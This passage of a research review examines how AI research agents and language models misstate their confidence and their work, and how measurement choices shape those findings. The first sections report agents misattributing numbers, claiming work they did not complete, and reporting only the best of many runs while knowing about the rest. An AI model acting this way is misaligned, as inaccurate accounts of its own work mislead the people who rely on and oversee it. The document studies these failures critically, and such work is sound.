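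The other three agents made a subtler mistake. They measured the share of photons that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event's duration. At 10 metres, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. When Eulig counted only photons that arrived within a nanosecond of the first, the order reversed: the share was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so a few late arrivals stretched the duration and made the rest look early. The agents had never calculated the share within the first nanosecond, so this looks more like faulty analysis than disregard for evidence they had seen.

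An agent can also check one claim carefully and then get another wrong. Eulig gave five agents a false statement about the particles, and all five rejected it after checking the data. One then defended its preferred measure by saying that muon arrival times spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds. Eulig alone judged the attempts and used only one simulation, so the study shows that such cases occur but not how common they are.

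He proposes turning an agent's explanation into a prediction and testing that prediction under conditions the agent didn't use to support the explanation. This catches the four broken rules. The other three cases required recalculating the result with a measure already known to work, which isn't possible for a genuinely new problem.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Readers tend to assume that the exact figures in a finished paper came from the experiment it describes. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each tackled fifteen open problems in science. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Many of those that failed had falsely reported the work done. For example, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

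The researchers traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions back to the agents' files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Among the 211 real results:

- 158 came from the experiment that the paper described.
- 47 appeared in the files only as something else, such as the result of a single run reported as the average of several.
- 6 did not appear in the files at all.

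The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automated checker had already matched to a source. After correcting for this, an estimated quarter to a third of the reported results lacked the right source.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents seldom invent numbers and mostly misattribute real ones. Their control weakens this conclusion. When they slightly altered the reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the agents' files. An invented number would therefore often match something too, and the annotators would have labelled it as misattributed. Some of the 47 matches were to unrelated lines, such as a timer reading. Others, such as a standard deviation reported as an average, look like genuine mix-ups.

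The labels show that the papers stated numbers more firmly than the evidence supported, but they don't record whether the errors made the agent's method look better.

Checking with another model may not catch these errors. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same excerpts as the human annotators, accepted 19 of the 47 numbers with the wrong source. The researchers' automated checker, which also compares the words around each number with the labels in the files, was stricter. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 were correct, but so were most of the numbers it could not approve.

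### Choosing which runs to report

Tracing a paper's numbers back to its results files can't detect selective reporting, because every reported number may be real. Suppose an agent trains the same model twenty times, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score will be about 1.9 points above the average, even though nothing has improved. If the paper reports only that score, a checker will find it in the right file and approve it.

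Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case from InnovationEval, a 2026 study by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their logs showed that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the researchers removed selection that broke the task's limits.

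On the benchmark of science papers, the AI judge recorded selective reporting in 5% of the relevant checks, compared with 52% for mismatches between the paper and the code. Selective reporting may be that much rarer, but it's also harder to detect, since a judge has to find the missing runs and work out whether the paper should have mentioned them.

### Whether preference training is the cause

Trehan and Chopra think their agents' optimism probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards models for being agreeable and helpful. Smyth and colleagues suggest a related cause. A grader who sees only the final report may score an honest admission of partial work below a claim of complete work. The grader in Lang and colleagues' CUDA example similarly preferred a log with the errors hidden. Reward models' preference for confident wording would add to the pressure to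 overstate.

Smyth and colleagues also suggest how training could produce false reports of completion even if graders made no mistakes. If a model could easily finish all its training tasks, learning to report completion would earn the same rewards as learning to complete the work. The difference would appear only later, on tasks long enough to make skipping work worthwhile.

Neither group tested its explanation by comparing a model before and after preference training. Wen and colleagues made this comparison and found that people approved more wrong answers after the training, but their models argued about passages and wrote short programs rather than reporting on long tasks.

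The best evidence about agents comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a full reading in 48.4% of the reviews where they hadn't read everything, though the rate might have been higher without the change. OpenAI's account supports the view that flawed rewards cause overclaiming, but it doesn't specifically identify human preferences as the source of the flaw.

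Other causes could produce the same optimism. Trehan and Chopra observed that agents that rely on earlier summaries can repeat the mistakes in them. They also point out that researchers seldom publish records of failed attempts, so a model may have learned from its training text that research reports usually end in success. To test the effect of preference training directly, researchers could give the same log of a failed experiment to versions of one model from before and after that training, and ask each to write the report. Because neither version would have to run the experiment, any difference between the reports would come from how the versions report it.

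## How much of the pattern comes from the method of measurement

Researchers have no direct record of how overconfident a model is, so their estimates depend on which questions they choose, how they ask for the model's confidence and how they turn its words into numbers. Changing one of these choices can shrink a result or even reverse it.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Suppose a model judges a question's difficulty correctly half the time, and otherwise falls back on its usual confidence of 80%. On questions of any given difficulty, its average confidence is then

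confidence = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 + 0.5 × accuracy

When the model gets 90% of the questions right, its confidence averages 85%, so it is underconfident by 5 points. When it gets 40% right, its confidence averages 60%, so it is overconfident by 20 points. Confidence and accuracy match only at 80%. This pattern of underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones is called the hard-easy effect, and psychologists have observed it in people since the 1970s. Noise in the model's confidence is enough to produce it.

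*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that random error can make the same judgements look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how researchers sort them. Imagine equal numbers of answers with a 40%, 60% and 80% chance of being right. At each of these levels, the stated confidence is equally often 20 points too low, exactly right or 20 points too high, so the errors average zero. But every answer given with 100% confidence has an 80% chance of being right, and every answer given with 20% confidence has a 40% chance. Sorting by stated confidence therefore shows overconfidence at the top and underconfidence at the bottom.

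Huang and colleagues sorted answers this way when they counted confident errors. They applied the same cut-off to base models, which were well calibrated above it, so the sorting alone can't explain the difference after post-training. But this comparison doesn't show whether post-training raised the probabilities in general or just made them noisier.

Psychologists have disputed how much overconfidence random error explains. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) directly criticizes Erev and colleagues' paper. Noise and bias can also occur together. If the model in the first example had a usual confidence of 95% instead of 80%, it would be overconfident at every accuracy below 95%.

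### Eleven models on six question sets

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for the hard-easy effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. Weighting the results for each question set by its number of questions gives lower averages, about 81% and 72%, but the same gap of 9 points.

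That gap hides large differences between the sets. These are averages over the 11 models:

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science questions | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN, reading comprehension | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR, logic puzzles | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval, predictions of lifespan | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval, judging supplied answers | 52% | 69% |

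The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. But the sets differ in more than difficulty. In HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers and planted errors in about half of them, so the 52% doesn't measure how hard the questions were. The prompt also presented these answers as the models' own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate answers higher when they appear in the model's own turn of the conversation, so this wording may have added to the overconfidence.

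### Predicting how long people live

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same:

1. The prompt gives a person's sex and a minimum age, such as an American man who has lived at least 25 years.
2. The model guesses the age at which the person will die.
3. It states the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.
4. The researchers calculate the actual probability from official American life tables.

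For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, the actual probability is

p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person reaches age i and qᵢ is the chance that someone of that age dies before the next birthday. Each answer therefore has an exact probability to compare with the model's confidence, instead of a single right-or-wrong result. Even the best possible guesses would be within the margin only 56.8% of the time on average.

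With a margin of 1 year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. A line through these two results has a slope of 0.56, so confidence rose just over half as fast as the actual probability.

Five of the models were reasoning models, according to their developers' marketing, and the other six were chat models. The two groups made almost equally good guesses but differed greatly in their confidence:

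| Result on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average actual probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Strength of the hard-easy effect | 0.17 | 0.73 |

In the last row, 0 means that confidence falls in step with the chance of success as questions get harder, and 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, scored 0.996.

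Some models may have known the life tables from training. An AI judge found strong signs of this in more than 70% of the answers from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which also had fairly weak hard-easy effects (0.18 and 0.33). Memorised tables therefore can't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage.

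The advantage also doesn't hold everywhere. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence but was right 52% of the time, the worst overconfidence of any model on that set. The labels don't divide the models cleanly, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers counted as a chat model, had a hard-easy effect of only 0.19.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found a similar insensitivity when models took a graduate economics exam. The models rated the very hardest problems as hard, but otherwise their difficulty ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded. Adding a misleading detail did the most damage on problems the models rated as easy.

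### What difficulty does to a benchmark

Under the formula at the start, the model would be overconfident by 27.5 points on a test where it gets 25% of the answers right, but underconfident on any test where it gets more than 80% right. Researchers often choose difficult questions because models make too few mistakes on easy ones. For example, o4-mini got most of the questions in SimpleQA wrong. Users can't determine from an average of such tests how overconfident a model is on the questions they ask.

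Results can look different on easier tests. In Michael and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o3 was right 97% to 98% of the time on the science questions, the reading questions and the logic puzzles, but its confidence averaged only 76% to 83%. Researchers who used only these three sets would have described o3 as seriously underconfident.

Comparisons of two models on the same questions are safer, as long as the models are similarly accurate. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration, ECE on HotpotQA was far lower than under the ordinary reward, while accuracy was almost the same. The hard-easy effect can't explain such a large difference in ECE. The effect is a greater concern when training also changes accuracy, as in several of Leng and colleagues' comparisons.

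Questions can also be misleading without being hard in general. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match each one to its writer: a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. The style of the answers suggested the wrong ages. The teenager's was the most formal and cautious, while the 45-year-old's was a casual answer about ice hockey tickets.

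Three of the six models did no better than guessing, with average confidence between 73% and 88%. In five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher in wrong answers. But the study used the same three texts in more than a thousand sessions. A model that treats formal writing as a sign of age will repeat the same confident mistake on these texts, but it would have been right, with the same confidence, on three more typical texts. Lee presents the study as evidence that the failure exists and doesn't estimate how common it is.

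Even on these texts, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, so it was underconfident by 27 points. Its accuracy also depended on the question format. It matched the teenager's text correctly in 33 of 36 attempts, but when it had to estimate the writer's age without a list of options, only 26% of its estimates counted as correct. An estimate usually counted as correct if it was within three years.

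### Opposite results for stated confidence

Studies also differ on whether models express more confidence when they are right or when they are wrong. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* found that models stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

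| | *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* | Meyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Questions | 200, half of them unanswerable | 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA |
| Request | "How confident are you in this answer?" | A number from 0 to 1 alongside the answer |
| AUROC | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.956 and 0.937 |

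The timing of the request probably explains little of this. Meyer and colleagues also asked about the same answers in a separate prompt afterwards, and AUROC was still 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Sonnet.

The choice of models matters more. Llama-3-8B had an AUROC of 0.586 on TriviaQA before Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained it to state its confidence accurately. Even on ordinary trivia, a small model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. But 0.586 is better than chance, so something else probably pushed the results in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* below 0.5.

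The unanswerable questions are a likely cause of the pattern. They covered invented people, fictional diseases, future events and made-up citations. Models were most confident about inventions that sounded plausible, and expressed more doubt about private or future events. The paper suggests that models learn to write fluently, and that they are highly confident in a fluent invention because nothing in the text interrupts it. TriviaQA doesn't test for this, because its questions are about real people and events.

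The paper's scoring method may also have contributed to the pattern. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated AUROC for stated confidence. For its other signals, it compared answerable questions with unanswerable ones rather than right answers with wrong ones. If a model confidently replies that an invented syndrome doesn't exist, it is correct, but its confidence would count as misplaced under this comparison. Such replies may have been common, because the models handled 75.8% of all the questions correctly. Even if they got every answerable question right, they must have handled more than half of the unanswerable ones correctly.

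Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both sets of questions to both groups of models and scoring every reply for correctness. So far, the high AUROC comes from strong models answering trivia, and the low one from small models taking a test with many trick questions.

### Reworded prompts and faulty answer keys

Meyer and colleagues' result is also less precise than its three decimal places imply, because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. A single error given more confidence than every right answer could have lowered DeepSeek's AUROC by as much as 0.11.

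The researchers tested how much the wording of the confidence question mattered by changing it while keeping each answer fixed. One version asked for the probability that the answer was right, on a scale from 0 to 100. Another asked for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from one. These versions changed confidence by an average of 4 to 8 points compared with the original follow-up question. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, confidence crossed 80%, so the wording would have changed which answers users saw in a system that showed only those above 80%.

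Asking for confidence in a separate prompt also changed the calibration. When DeepSeek gave its confidence along with the answer, its expected calibration error was 0.029. When it rated the same answers afterwards, its confidence averaged 77.6%, compared with an accuracy of 90.9%. The same model could therefore appear well calibrated or clearly underconfident, depending on when researchers asked for its confidence.

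The answer key also contained mistakes, which can make a confident, correct answer look like overconfidence. Automatic scoring initially marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers and 12 of Sonnet's as wrong. When the researchers checked these by hand, they found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right, and they dropped one disputed question about the origin of French fries. The key had credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, when the correct number is eight.

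They checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers marked right remained in the results. Huang and colleagues had found that very few of the confident answers marked wrong in their study were actually right. The results may differ because strong models make fewer real errors, so mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

In a further test, DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave its confidence in each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked the claims against Wikipedia and judged that 20 of the 100 contradicted the article, but the researchers upheld only five of those verdicts. The final count was 83 claims supported, five contradicted and 12 without enough evidence to decide.

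Confidence averaged 91.9% for the supported claims and 83.0% for the contradicted ones, with an AUROC of 0.884. The comparison included only five errors, one of which had a confidence of at least 90%. It also left out the 12 undecided claims, which would have been the most relevant to whether models are less confident when evidence is thin.

### Turning words into numbers

Most chatbot replies contain no percentage, so researchers have to estimate how sure the wording sounds. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, built a large set of human ratings for this purpose:

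1. Four models wrote 40,000 sentences meant to express five levels of confidence, from high confidence to complete uncertainty.
2. Crowdworkers rated 10,000 of the sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each.
3. The researchers identified a group of reliable raters and calculated the range of their ratings at each level.
4. They discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average for its level.
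5. They kept the sentences that still had at least three ratings, and used the average as the human score.

Filtering left only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. It removed careless answers, such as a rating of 100 for a refusal, but it must also have removed honest disagreement, so the final scores make people look more unanimous than they are. Tao and colleagues accept that readers could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70% confidence.

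AI judges were tested against these scores. With an established prompt for scoring decisiveness, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 17 points for GPT-5 and 20 points for the smaller GPT-5-mini. With a simpler prompt, it was about 14 points for both. A small program trained on human ratings had a typical error of 7 points, but its training ratings had passed through the same filter, which made the scores easier to predict.

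Errors of this size make it hard to compare a sentence's assertiveness with a model's internal confidence, because a gap of 15 points could be the judge's error. Asking which of two sentences sounds more certain avoids the numerical scale, but Belem and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about that too.

### Words and numbers can rank models differently

Tao and colleagues also compared the confidence in models' wording with the confidence they stated as a number. These are the AUROCs for two of the models on SimpleQA:

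| Model | Wording, ordinary prompt | Wording, told to hedge when unsure | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Claude's wording was a better guide to correctness than GPT-5's, but GPT-5's numerical confidence was better than Claude's. Testing only one of these measures would have led to the wrong choice of model for users who rely on the other. The instruction to hedge cut Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.54 to 0.20, while GPT-5's stayed at 0.47. Results from an ordinary prompt therefore show a model's default behavior, which may be far from the best it can do.

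Tao and colleagues counted refusals as answers with zero confidence when calculating AUROC, but left them out of ECE. A model that often declines questions it can't answer would get a high AUROC even if its wording in the remaining answers carried little information about whether they were correct. The improvement in Claude's AUROC could therefore come from refusing more often as well as from better hedging.

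### What "very likely" means

Another way to interpret a model's words is to see how often it is right when it uses them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, first collected the average value that people give to 115 expressions from earlier psychological research. They then found the values that best predicted whether a model's answers were correct. For an answer with an average value of c over its expressions, the fitting penalty was

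−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A further term kept similar phrases close together, because some of them were rare. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o on SciQ:

| Phrase | Value from people | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
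| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

These values measure how GPT-4o's use of each phrase related to its correctness on one set of science questions, after a prompt had given it a list of expressions to use. GPT-4o wasn't asked what the phrases mean, so the values don't show how it interprets them. The value of exactly 0 for "likely" is hard to take literally, since it would mean that every such answer was wrong. The lowest and highest values are exactly 0 and 1, so the results may also have been rescaled to fill that range. The order of the phrases is more informative. GPT-4o's "I think" was more closely associated with right answers than its "very likely" was, whereas people give "very likely" the higher value.

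The choice of values can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's wording had an AUROC of 0.41 with the human values, which means its more confident answers were more likely to be wrong. With the fitted values, the AUROC was about 0.60, which means the more confident answers were more likely to be right. The first result is the relevant one for a reader who knows only the ordinary meanings of the words, while the second is useful to a program that can learn from past answers how a model uses these words.

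Fitted values also carry over to some extent between models. When Duan and colleagues fitted values to one model's answers on SciQ and used them to judge another's, AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.72. That is better than chance, so the models use these phrases in somewhat similar ways, but a single table of meanings won't suit every model.

### Counting hesitant phrases

Some researchers count types of phrase instead of giving each phrase a value. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 225 essays: 75 by expert writers, 75 by non-expert writers and 75 by four AI models. An AI annotator marked two types of cautious language. "Genuine" markers, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", limit a claim or point to evidence for it. "Performed" hesitancy sounds uncertain without tying the doubt to anything specific.

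| Markers per sentence | Experts | Non-experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |

Bakhshi reports that performed hesitancy is twice as common in AI writing as in human writing, and concludes that this higher rate is a signature of AI writing. But the models may have added remarks about uncertainty because the prompts asked for them. The prompts told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". The human essays came from magazines and websites, and their writers had no such instructions.

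Bakhshi argues that the instruction probably reduced performed hesitancy, so the real difference may be larger. But the instruction could equally have increased that hesitancy. One reason to suspect an increase is that 24% of the AI essays left their main question open, compared with 3% of the experts' essays and 8% of the non-experts'. Researchers could test this by giving human writers the same instruction or by removing it from the models' prompts.

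The study's main score has the same problem. With D for rhetorical devices per sentence, P for performed hesitancy and G for genuine markers, the score is

D × P / (G + 1)

The AI essays had an average score of 0.017, and the experts' essays 0.009. G + 1 is almost the same for both (1.24 and 1.28), but P, which measures performed hesitancy, is twice as high in the AI essays. The difference in performed hesitancy is therefore enough to explain the difference in score without any further gap between style and evidence.

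The counts may also be unreliable, because Bakhshi did not formally test the annotator against human coders. Even perfect counts wouldn't show whether the caution was justified, because the study did not rate the evidence for the essays' claims. Counts can show that one group of texts uses certain phrases more often than another and, with matched instructions, could show whether models do so by default.

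### How the main findings depend on these choices

For many of the main findings about models' confidence, a different choice of method would weaken the result, and for some it could reverse it:

| Finding | Choice it depends on | What changes with another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues counted many times more confident errors after post-training | Averaging probabilities over the whole answer | Weaker, though still present, where answers stayed the same length |
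| Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise hedged answers | Testing open admissions of doubt | Could reverse. GPT-4V preferred answers about images with more hedges |
| Lovén and colleagues' theory predicts the same inflation for weak and strong claims | Approval that rises in a straight line, with a Brier score | Changes form. With a threshold, only claims in the middle rise |
| Damani and colleagues nearly eliminated ECE by rewarding calibration | Testing on the type of question used in training | Weaker. ECE was much higher on new tasks |
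| Tayebi Arasteh found grades of evidence in models' activations that the models did not state | Taking most grades from one database of single trials | Could disappear. A classifier that counted words and letters predicted the grades better |
| Belem and colleagues found that models often change the certainty of findings in news rewrites | Counting slight changes | Weaker. Clear changes were much less common |
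| Singha Roy and colleagues found material smoothing in many of the research agents' conclusions | Counting scores of 3 or more out of 5 | Weaker. Scores of 4 or more were much less common |
| Smyth and colleagues found that most incomplete file reviews were misleading | Counting unmentioned gaps, on long and tedious tasks | Weaker. About half made a false claim, and the rate may be much lower on everyday tasks |
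| Michael and colleagues found average overconfidence of 9 points | The mix of easy and hard questions | Reverses on the easiest sets |
| Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | Strong models and ordinary trivia | Reversed in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, with small models and many unanswerable questions |
| Tao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's wording was a better guide than GPT-5's | Measuring words instead of numbers | Reverses with stated numbers |
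| Bakhshi found twice as much performed hesitancy in AI essays | Telling only the models to discuss uncertainty | Unknown. The difference could shrink or grow with matched instructions |
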